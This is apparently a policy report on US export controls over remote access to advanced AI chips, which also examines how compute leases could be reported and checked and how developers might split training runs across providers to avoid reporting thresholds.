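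Lawyers are already turning the rule into contract terms. The law firm Katten advises data center owners to ask customers what they will use the computing power for, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit and suspend the service. It also recommends keeping a running total of the TPP allocated to each group of related customers. If operators follow this advice, many operators of foreign data centers will soon have records of their leases in TPP, the unit BIS uses. BIS will see those records only if it asks for them or an exporter submits them.

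BIS explains in the rule's preamble that the licence requirement also covers access "for" a restricted company. The exporter must so consider customers from other countries that train models for a restricted company, help train them, or supply it with models. The Singaporean engineering firm that trains a model for a client in Shanghai would be such a customer, even if nobody in China owns a share in it.

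Supplying models is the broadest of these activities. Read literally, it could include a Singaporean developer that trains a model for the general market and sells API access to thousands of customers, one of which is Chinese. BIS's wording does not clearly prevent that one account from making the developer's whole cluster count towards the threshold, though this would be a strange result. The outcome may depend on how BIS applies the rule, or on whether it changes the wording after the comment period.

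### Chips that are already abroad

An export licence normally applies to a shipment, but many of the chips that Chinese companies rent left the United States, or the factory in Taiwan, long ago. To cover these chips, BIS treats a change in how a data center uses them as a transfer within the country, which it can license even if the chips don't move. If a Thai data center serves only Thai customers in 2026 and rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba in 2027, BIS regards the new lease as a transfer, and the data center must get permission first. This applies even if the current owner bought the building with the servers already in it and had no part in importing them.

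Since 19 November, suppliers that ship without a licence have had to tell recipients about this duty. Katten says the notice must be in writing and mention BIS's guidance on customer checks. So a data center that later rents to a restricted company will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the duty, at least for chips it received after that date.

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. VOA reports that BIS guidance issued on 1 December 2026 gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and confirmed that BIS would review requests case by case. AnJie Broad stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. An operator that applied on the day of the guidance would have given BIS 78 days to decide.

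The consequences of missing the deadline are uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that data centers that miss it will "face future export restrictions", which might mean only that they could no longer buy American chips. AnJie Broad thinks BIS could go further and treat continued service as an unauthorized change of use, with fines or a place on the Entity List. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind for the latter. The difference between these readings matters a great deal to an operator that has all the chips it needs, because the threat of losing future supplies would not worry it much until it wanted to expand.

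The rule also treats existing leases differently from hardware that was already on its way when the rule took effect. Exporters can complete qualifying shipments of that hardware under the old rules until 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

### The exception for recommender systems

A data center does not need this licence for computing power provided only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify, nor does a cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model at night.

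Under the exception, the exporter does not need prior approval but must send BIS a report that gives the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the exporter has carried out. BIS therefore knows who gets the computing power and how much, but has to rely on a declaration about what the chips do.

The exception could cover a large share of Chinese rentals. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and is probably the main tenant of the biggest data centers in Johor. Chris McGuire, quoted in ChinaTalk, warned that a broad interpretation could make the exception "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Modern recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, so an inspector could not tell from the equipment whether a tenant qualified.

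BIS has left some doubt about whether existing services can use the exception. Katten found that the preamble lets data centers serving recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a licence. The rule itself exempts them without a time limit. Until BIS resolves the contradiction, an operator that relies on the exception risks operating without a required licence.

### How BIS decides

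BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case but, according to ChinaTalk, has not said what factors it will consider. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. It presumes that it will deny applications to sell most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies, so under the written policy a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a B200 in Norway than of buying one.

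So far, an operator seeking a licence to rent out computing power has to guess what would persuade officials. BIS has been more specific about selling certain less powerful chips, including the H200, to China. Under its January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its remote users. BIS could attach similar conditions to licences for rented computing power, for example by approving a lease only if the customer agrees not to sublet the chips.

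The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on where the chips are going. It applies regardless of who the tenants are, even below the 12 million TPP threshold. The same data center can need a licence under one requirement but not the other. Oracle, an American company, runs a data center on the Indonesian island of Batam that researchers link to Chinese tenants. Oracle doesn't need a licence under the destination requirement to import chips there. But if it provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, it needs one under the remote access control, which has no exception for American operators.

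### Whether BIS already had the power

The strongest legal objection to the rule is that BIS had previously advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity. It issued that opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies relied on this advice for more than a decade. Both opinions predate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS now acts, but WilmerHale read the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under that Act.

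BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand that authority by extending export controls to the remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill, and considers it unclear whether the agency has the authority, without the bill, for every part of the rule it has now issued.

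On the other reading, BIS is still controlling goods. Nobody disputes that it can require a licence for an H100 or refuse one because of how the recipient will use the chip. The new rule would then be another restriction on the use of hardware, and an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has. This argument is strongest for a new shipment to a data center that already has Chinese tenants. It is weaker when an operator that has owned its chips for years signs a new customer, because the only new event is the sale of a service.

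The second dispute is about how the 2023 licence requirement for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country applies to past deals. BIS now says that this requirement "has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. In its view, chips are also "for" a company that buys them through someone else or remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's total computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

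The older requirement, as BIS reads it, can apply where the new one does not. If a small data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, the company gets only 9.5 million TPP but uses 60 percent of the site, so the 2023 requirement would apply. If a data center with 100,000 H100s rents 5,000 to the same company, the company gets 79 million TPP but uses only 5 percent of the site, so the new rule would apply instead.

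In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) stated that the requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and remained in force. Hogan Lovells (2026) trace the requirement to the 2023 regulation, from which the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another section. This supports BIS on the requirement's age, but it does not settle whether a chip is "for" a company that only rents time on it. In the same guidance, BIS told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips.

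Critics find the broader reading hard to reconcile with BIS's actions at the time. National Law Review calls it retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying data centers that train models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence uses. If most large leases to Chinese companies had already needed a licence, one would expect BIS to have said so in that warning. BIS could answer that the warning dealt with a different control and did not need to list the others.

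The invitation to self-report could alert BIS to old leases that no register recorded. But a company that believes its lease was lawful has little reason to report it, and one that fears its lease was unlawful would be giving BIS evidence against itself. Katten recommend talking to a lawyer before reporting.

### Early effects

Some of the best-known cancellations did not require the new rule. Oracle gave up its lease to Tencent in early November after American officials expressed concern, about two weeks before BIS released the rule. Informal pressure can evidently stop a very large lease, but only if officials know about the lease and the supplier has reasons to keep them happy.

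The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their own data centers in Southeast Asia also fell under older controls, because Chinese companies would have received the chips. BIS returned the applications without a decision, which had much the same effect as a refusal because the applicants could not import the chips without a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that approval would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies already rent abroad. The applications also show that pre-clearance records how much a customer wants before it gets anything, which leaks rarely reveal.

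Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has lost a $150 million lease in Indonesia. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 6,800 H100s for a year, nine times the threshold. According to VOA, a person familiar with the company's operations told Reuters that losing all access to computing power abroad could push Moonshot's major releases more than a year apart, instead of about six months. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one source said the new restrictions could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, so the rule can hardly explain the whole delay.

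Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects the effects to differ between developers. He told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers with advanced Nvidia chips, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

ChinaTalk estimated the effect on China as a whole by modelling how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay Chinese companies by roughly five or six months. The share that BIS will stop is the least certain number in the model and accounts for about half the spread in its results. It depends on how many licences BIS grants, how it interprets the recommender exception and how many customers hide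 behind intermediaries. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote.

### Deals that need no licence

The largest gap in the export rules is data centers in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this, but raises the possibility that Chinese developers will move their rentals to American data centers in the meantime.

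Chips below certain performance limits are also exempt, though AnJie Broad says many people wrongly believe the rule covers every AI chip. It covers the A100, the H100 and their successors, and comparable chips from AMD, but many cheaper models fall outside it. A customer could rent more of the weaker chips instead, although linking thousands of slow chips to train a large model is inefficient.

Chips made entirely without American technology would be outside US jurisdiction, but few advanced chips clearly meet that description. Even Huawei's Ascend chips, the obvious candidates, may not. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them "risks violating" US export rules, because Huawei may have designed or produced them with controlled technology. A data center operator in Malaysia that rents out Ascend chips might therefore be breaking one American rule even though another does not require it to have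 a licence. BIS would have little leverage over the operator if it did not want to buy American chips.

Most private deals fall outside the rule simply because no restricted company takes part. If a French developer rents 50,000 H100s from a neocloud in Norway, the server maker has to ask about the neocloud's customers before shipping the servers. If it finds that none of them is Chinese or otherwise restricted, it needs no licence. It keeps the answers in its compliance files, and neither BIS nor any Norwegian authority receives a record of the lease under this rule.

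## Reporting deals after signing, and adding up divided ones

In a transaction report, one or both parties tell an authority about a deal after they sign it. Such a report would put the French developer's lease on record without making anyone wait for permission, and the authority could then compare the lease with others. Since 2023, governments have written or drafted several such reporting duties for AI, but none would make compute providers report all their large leases.

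### What a report on a compute lease could contain

There is no standard form for reporting a compute lease. The following fields would cover the lease of 5,000 H100s in the earlier test case.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | One code that both parties use | Existence |
| Supplier, customer and their ultimate owners | Registered names and company identifiers | Parties |
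| Chip type and number | 5,000 H100s | Quantity |
| Site | Address of the data center | Quantity, by comparison with import and power records |
| Start and end dates | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Quantity |
| Chip-hours supplied | Up to 43.8 million | Quantity |
| Declared use | Training a language model | Use, as the customer describes it |

At signing, the parties know only how much the customer has reserved. They would have to report again later to record what the provider supplied, and whenever they extended, reduced or cancelled the lease. For example, the monthly payments that Anthropic expected to make to SpaceX more than doubled between the disclosures of May and October 2026.

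If both parties report, an authority can pair their reports and compare them field by field. Suppose the provider reports leasing 5,000 H100s to a developer, but the developer reports only 3,000. One of them may have made a typing error, or the developer may have sublet 2,000 chips and left them out. An official can ask for the invoices and any sublease. An unmatched report is also useful because it shows that the other company has failed to file. But if both companies hide the lease by not filing, the authority has no reports to compare.

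To find a lease that both parties are hiding, an authority needs reports from companies further up the supply chain. If exporters report that a data center received 10,000 H100s and the operator's lease reports cover 6,000, the other 4,000 must be idle, in use by the operator, no longer in the building, or rented out without a report.

### The lapsed US duty to report training runs and clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the broadest reporting duty so far. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training activities, who owned the weights, how they were protected, and how the models performed in safety tests.

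The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 100,000 at 16-bit. In the units of the export rules, that speed at 8-bit precision is 800 million TPP, 67 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

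The cluster reports did not have to name tenants. A provider that rented 60,000 H100s to twelve customers could file the same report as a developer that kept all 60,000 for itself. The lease of 5,000 H100s in the test case would have been far too small to report.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent version under which companies would notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ operations but raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. A company would sometimes have had to report a training run before it began, but it could have started the run without waiting for a reply.

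President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. Even in force, the duty would have been hard to check. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act had practical means of detecting violations, such as random inspections. A developer that rented from five compute providers would have had to add up its own computing and report the total, but BIS would have had no reports from the providers to compare it with.

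### Reports from cloud companies on foreign training runs

The Commerce Department's cloud proposal of January 2024 would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and report some transactions. An American provider would have had to report a transaction within 15 days if it knew the transaction could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. Foreign resellers would have reported to their American supplier, which would have passed the information on.

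These fields are close to those in a full report on a lease. The hard part is deciding when to file. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) sets no number of operations above which a model counts as large. It leaves the technical conditions to later "interpretive rules", which the department could have updated as models grew. It also uses export law's definition of knowledge, so deliberate ignorance would not have protected a provider. But a provider that rented out a modest cluster might honestly not know that the customer was using four others for the same model.

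The proposal has not taken effect, so the largest cloud companies still have no such duty. In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share information about them with the government. It thinks providers probably collect some of this information anyway, particularly about large customers, but considers this "informal awareness" insufficient.

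### Monthly reports from chip exporters

Under the remote access rule, exporters that ship advanced chips without a licence to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries must report the shipments every month. According to National Law Review, each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and product code
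- the TPP and quantity
- the date of the transaction.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so exporters had one day to report servers shipped on 30 November 2026 but have until 4 January 2027 to report those shipped on 1 December. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that filing is a condition of the exemption. An exporter that doesn't report may therefore have needed a licence.

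BIS will therefore be able to count the chips that American companies send to their data centers in these five countries, but it may not learn who rents them. If Oracle imports 10,000 chips to its data center on Batam, the exporter must name Oracle and any "additional end users". It is unclear whether that phrase includes tenants, and BIS's older advice on rented computing power suggests that it does not. However, the new rule's preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, calls a company the "primary" remote end user of a data center if it uses more than half of the computing power there. Exporters might reasonably conclude that they should name a tenant of that size, but they would still have no reason to name ten tenants that each use a tenth of the site.

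BIS also receives reports from an earlier stage of the supply chain. A January 2025 rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed to improve reporting on chip designers that are newer customers of chip factories. Some of these designers could try to order powerful chips for a restricted company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports for designers with "authorized" status. BIS can therefore follow some chips from the factory to the data center. Its records don't cover rentals, except that exporters who rely on the exception for recommender systems must name the customer.

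### Malaysia's plan for data centers

Malaysia has the opposite problem. It hosts the chips but has kept few records of them. It does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centers tell the government who their end users are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export American AI chips. Companies in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves Chinese customers. Nvidia may know more than the government, because it requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers. It also requires them to limit Chinese business to 49 percent.

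On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released the remote access rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose more. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data center would disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they were importing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds power consumption and the identities of very large customers to the list. The government intends to monitor data centers throughout their lives, not just when it approves them.

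Johari was mainly concerned about smuggling. He acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. If a company declares 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 14 megawatts at full load, but its site never draws more than a few, officials would have a good reason to visit. Smaller discrepancies would be much less informative. Shipping 2,000 of the chips abroad would reduce the draw by 2.8 megawatts, but so might a month with fewer jobs. Tom's Hardware also points out that chips can be installed long after import, and that the same power could supply different numbers of chips, depending on their type and the building's efficiency. It concludes that verification would be reliable only if inspectors counted the chips or there were some way to track each one. The minister did not say whether operators would have to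 report serial numbers or allow inspections.

The plan has since become narrower in one respect. It covers only chips that are subject to US export controls, Johari said in a written reply reported in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A cluster of chips outside those controls would not appear in the figures, even if a developer used it to train a large model. Malaysia's record would therefore help the US enforce its rules but would not cover all the computing power in the country.

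According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the ministry had no details from operators about their Chinese customers on 24 November and planned to collect them as the new duties came in. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that operators had never had to provide this information and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data center bill to Parliament in 2027, so the duty will probably not have the force of law before February, when the 90 days that BIS has given existing data centers run out.

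The United States has given Malaysia a reason to continue. In the preamble to the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and mentions import restrictions and further licence requirements as possible responses.

### The precedent of over-the-counter swaps

Governments have already required companies to report private contracts on a very large scale, including over-the-counter swaps. In these swaps, two parties agree directly, rather than through an exchange, to make future payments to each other. One may pay a fixed interest rate and receive a variable one. In a credit default swap, the seller compensates the buyer if a named company fails to pay its debts. By mid-2008, the amounts on which such contracts were based totalled more than $600 trillion worldwide, although the parties owed each other far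 less. Regulators had no complete record of who had promised what to whom.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, traders feared that sellers of protection on its debt might have to pay up to $400 billion. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, a company owned by the financial industry, kept a voluntary record of many of these contracts. It found that most of them offset each other, and the net payments came to about $5.2 billion. If the record had been better known, it might have prevented some of the panic. But the record left out many custom-made contracts of the kind that the insurer AIG had sold. The Federal Reserve had to lend AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman's bankruptcy.

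In September 2009, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh agreed that parties should report all such contracts to trade repositories, companies that collect the reports and give regulators access to them. The United States put this into law in 2010 and the European Union in 2012. In the United States only one party reports a swap, usually the bank or dealer, while in the European Union both parties had to report from February 2014 so that repositories could compare their accounts.

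A repository can match two parties' reports only if they describe the contract in the same way. Regulators therefore adopted three codes: a legal entity identifier for each company, a unique transaction identifier for each contract, and a unique product identifier for each type of contract. The entity identifier also links to information on the company's parents, which would be useful when compute customers have many subsidiaries. In Europe, the parties often failed to agree on a transaction identifier before they filed, so a repository had two reports of the same swap and could not reliably match them.

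The early data was poor in the United States as well. In 2012 a JPMorgan trader known as the London Whale lost the bank about $6 billion on credit derivatives. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees most American swaps, said its staff could not find those trades in the new data. Some firms also failed to report many of their trades. In 2017 the British regulator fined Merrill Lynch £34.5 million for not reporting 68.5 million transactions in exchange-traded derivatives, which the European rules also cover. In the early 2020s, European repositories still could not match millions of open contracts with a report from the other party.

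This record does not clearly favour either system. Two-sided reporting reveals mistakes that a single report would miss, but it doubles the number of reports and produces many false mismatches. Since 2020, the European Union has made banks report on behalf of their smaller non-financial customers, which brings it closer to the American system for those contracts. For compute leases, a reasonable compromise might be to have providers report every large lease and customers report only when their total passes a threshold. An authority could then compare each large customer's total with the sum of its providers' reports, without requiring small customers to report.

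The timetable is also discouraging. More than four years passed between the G20 agreement and the first compulsory reports in Europe, and the EU did not introduce a fully revised set of more than 200 fields until April 2024. A government that wanted usable data on compute leases sooner would have to decide on the identifiers and units before the first reports were due.

### How compute leases differ from swaps

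A swap's terms largely determine its risk. If a regulator knows the parties, the amount, the rates and the dates, it can calculate who will owe what under different conditions. The terms of a compute lease only limit what the customer can do, so even a perfect report on a lease of 5,000 H100s would be the same whether the customer trained a model or used one to answer queries.

Swaps are also more uniform than compute contracts. Most use standard legal documents, and dealers quote prices for common types all day. Compute contracts use a variety of units, and some let the provider replace one type of chip with another during the lease. The parties would have to convert the quantities into common units before an authority could add them up. TPP and chip-hours could serve as those units, but the parties could not reliably convert a megawatt contract for a building not yet equipped.

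Every swap has two parties, at least on paper, but a company that trains a model in-house signs no contract. A reporting system based entirely on transactions would miss that training unless the rules treated the company's supply to itself as a reportable deal.

The G20 countries wanted roughly the same thing from swap reports but still had trouble sharing them. Until Congress changed the law in 2015, foreign regulators had to promise compensation for certain legal costs before they could see data in American repositories. Governments that compete over AI have less reason to share. Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with less oversight.

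### One training run in five leases

A customer can hide a large project from its suppliers by dividing it among them. Archegos Capital Management, an American investment firm, did something similar when it used swaps with several banks to bet on the same few shares. By March 2021 its positions had reached about $160 billion. Each bank could see its own contracts but had to rely on what Archegos told it about the others. When the shares fell, the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. American rules did not require anyone to report this type of swap until November 2021. The European markets regulator used reports filed under European law to trace how the firm's positions had grown, but only after the firm had collapsed.

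The same arithmetic applies to compute. Suppose a developer rents 750 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of their peak speed. At its peak an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days have 7.776 million seconds, so the job comes to:

750 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the lease costs about $4 million. Its 11.9 million TPP is also just below the export threshold. But if the developer signs such a lease with each of five providers, it has 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, for about $20 million.

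No single provider can see this. Each has an accurate record of a medium-sized customer with 750 chips, and could inspect every invoice, read its network logs and check the customer's owners without learning of the four other leases. Asking the customer would help only if the customer told the truth.

The developer would still have to notify the European Commission if it placed the model on the European market, because that duty applies to the whole training run, not to each lease. Dividing the computing power among several leases makes it easier to break the rule unnoticed. If all five providers reported to one authority, the authority could group the reports by customer and find that one company had access to 3,750 H100s. It could then compare the total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ with the developer's notifications and, if there were none, ask the developer why.

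The total is only the most computing power that any one model could have used. The developer might have trained five separate models, each well below the threshold, or used all the chips to serve customers. To group leases signed by five subsidiaries, the authority also has to know that they share a parent. If the developer instead uses five companies with unrelated owners on paper, their reports will look like those of ordinary customers, and officials would have to look for other links, such as a shared source of payment or logins from the same office.

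### How low the reporting threshold would have to be

A duty to report only leases above 10²⁵ FLOP would not reveal any of the five. To detect divided projects, the authority has to set the reporting threshold for providers well below the size of the project it wants to find. The table assumes that the authority wants to know of any developer that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP on rented H100s, again at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed.

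| Providers report leases above | Largest unreported 90-day lease | Price at $2.50 per chip-hour | Unreported leases needed to exceed 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 H100s | $17.5 million | 2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 320 H100s | $1.75 million | 11 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 H100s | $175,000 | 101 |

At the lowest of these thresholds, a developer would need more than a hundred leases to stay hidden, which would be expensive to organise. But providers would also have to report many university groups and small companies that rent a handful of servers for a few months. A threshold of 10²⁴ seems more practical, since a developer would need eleven providers, or eleven convincing identities, and would have to prevent anyone from linking them.

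The authority must also choose a period for adding up a customer's leases. Otherwise a developer could rent 320 chips, return them after 90 days and rent them again under a new contract. Anti-money-laundering rules have the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together those a customer makes on the same day. Splitting a payment to avoid the report is itself a crime, called structuring.

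Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, borrow the term "structuring" for AI. They assume that a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date. They would regard a detection system as "effectively safe" if it forced an evader to take three years or more. An authority that followed this reasoning would add up each customer's leases over at least 18 months.

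Seferis and Fist distinguish between doing the parts of a training run one after another and doing them at the same time. In a sequential run, the developer trains the model for 90 days at one provider, saves the partly trained weights, and continues at the next. The five leases would take 450 days, or about 15 months, which still fits within the 18. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest method, since the training itself hardly changes. It leaves some evidence, because each later provider would see the customer load a large model before starting. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and several times that with the extra data needed to resume training. Honest customers also upload models to adapt, so an upload would be a reason to look at the customer's other leases but would not prove wrongdoing.

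Their detection method relies on providers identifying their customers, recording how the hardware is used, and reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body. The reports could replace each customer's name with a code, as long as every provider used the same code for the same customer. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical, and they see the main obstacle to shared reporting as political. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs, but reports from those companies alone would not be enough, because all five providers in the example could be smaller. Many neoclouds can supply 750 H100s, so the reporting duty would have to include them.

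### Training across distant sites

The developer could use all five clusters at once and finish in 90 days. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires much faster connections than the internet offers between distant buildings. Newer methods reduce this communication by having each site train its own complete copy of the model on different data for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other sites. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that achieved similar results to standard training with about 500 times less communication. But these experiments used only four servers with eight H100s each, and Seferis and Fist say it is unknown whether the approach would work for the largest models.

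*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less reassuring about detection. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model several groups trained together over the internet, whose sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. A provider might notice regular bursts of data going to the same few addresses. If the five clusters in the example each sent a full 200-gigabyte update at that rate, each provider would see about 680 terabytes leave its network over 90 days. But the developer could hide the pattern by compressing the updates or changing the intervals. The paper finds that such training methods make parallel division "significantly more feasible than before", though its authors are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

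A later study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), simulates a well-funded developer that avoids a reporting duty by keeping every cluster below the threshold. Even with ordinary home internet connections of 100 megabits a second and no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site, the simulated developer can train a model above most regulatory thresholds within two years. If slow communication caused no losses, 25 such sites running at 40 percent of their peak could perform 10²⁵ operations in that time, and 250 could perform 10²⁶. In practice, more sites would be needed. These results suggest that lowering the reporting threshold cannot by itself stop a determined developer, and the study also considers tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

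These countermeasures work because a project that divides its computing among 250 sites still needs someone to pay for them all and the same engineers to run them. An accountant who follows the payments could therefore connect the sites even if no provider's report is large enough to attract attention.

What providers report matters as much as how many of them report. If they report only jobs they have identified as training, a customer can keep its training out of the total by making it look like something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry (2026)* warns that the defence against divided runs fails if tenants can disguise their work like this. A duty to report all chip-hours, whatever their use, would avoid this weakness, but the authority could not tell from the reports whether a company had trained a large model or spent the year answering customers' queries.

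## Checking what rented computing power was used for

Training and inference make different demands on chips, networks and power supplies, so a compute provider can often tell them apart without reading the customer's code or data. The evidence ranges from ordinary bills to the results of repeating part of a training run. More intrusive methods usually support more specific conclusions but need more cooperation from the customer, the provider or the chipmaker.

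Any check has to allow for the possibility that a customer misdescribes its work to the provider, or that a provider gives an authority false records. The provider's own measurements help with the first problem but do little about the second.

### Bills and allocation records

From its billing records, a provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done, which Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget. Suppose again that a developer rents 1,000 H100s for six months, or about 15.7 million seconds. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of the peak, the budget is:

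1,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (15.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even if the developer spent the whole lease training one model. At 8-bit precision and the same efficiency, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The chips could not reach the New York and California thresholds of 10²⁶. Even at their full 8-bit peak for six months, they would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of that amount. The bill is therefore enough to rule out a very large training run on these chips, but not a run near the EU's threshold or part of a larger run that continued elsewhere.

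The way the chips are connected is another clue to their use. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a customer who asked for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. A linked group of 1,000 chips could be used for that or for other work.

Providers already have this evidence, and Heim and colleagues think a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter. An authority would still have to trust the provider's copy, although it could check the bills against the customer's payments.

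### Power, network traffic and chip activity

In each step of training, the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how to change each weight (the backward pass) and update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model over it once. Chips that train a model together also exchange results in a regular pattern and have little contact with the internet, whereas chips that serve users constantly receive queries and send answers.

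Heim and colleagues suggest how a provider could turn these differences into a routine check:

1. List the hardware configurations it offers that could efficiently train a large model.
2. Run known jobs on each configuration and record the readings.
3. Use the recordings to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that assigns jobs to categories.
4. Ask customers to declare what they will run, compare the declarations with the readings, and follow up doubtful cases.

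Interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 showed that providers often already collect such readings to improve their services. Nscale's lender required it to look for anomalies in Spring's computing, and Nscale would presumably have started with similar data.

Workload classification has improved quickly. Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on AI jobs with ten different model designs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliably separating training, inference and other work as an open question. Two years later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reported 98.2 percent accuracy in detecting whether a chip was training a model.

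The study used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data flow, and took each once a second. It covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. The classifier recognised 98.9 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. Taking these readings does not noticeably slow the customer's job, whereas a more detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used adds at least 1,200 percent to the running time.

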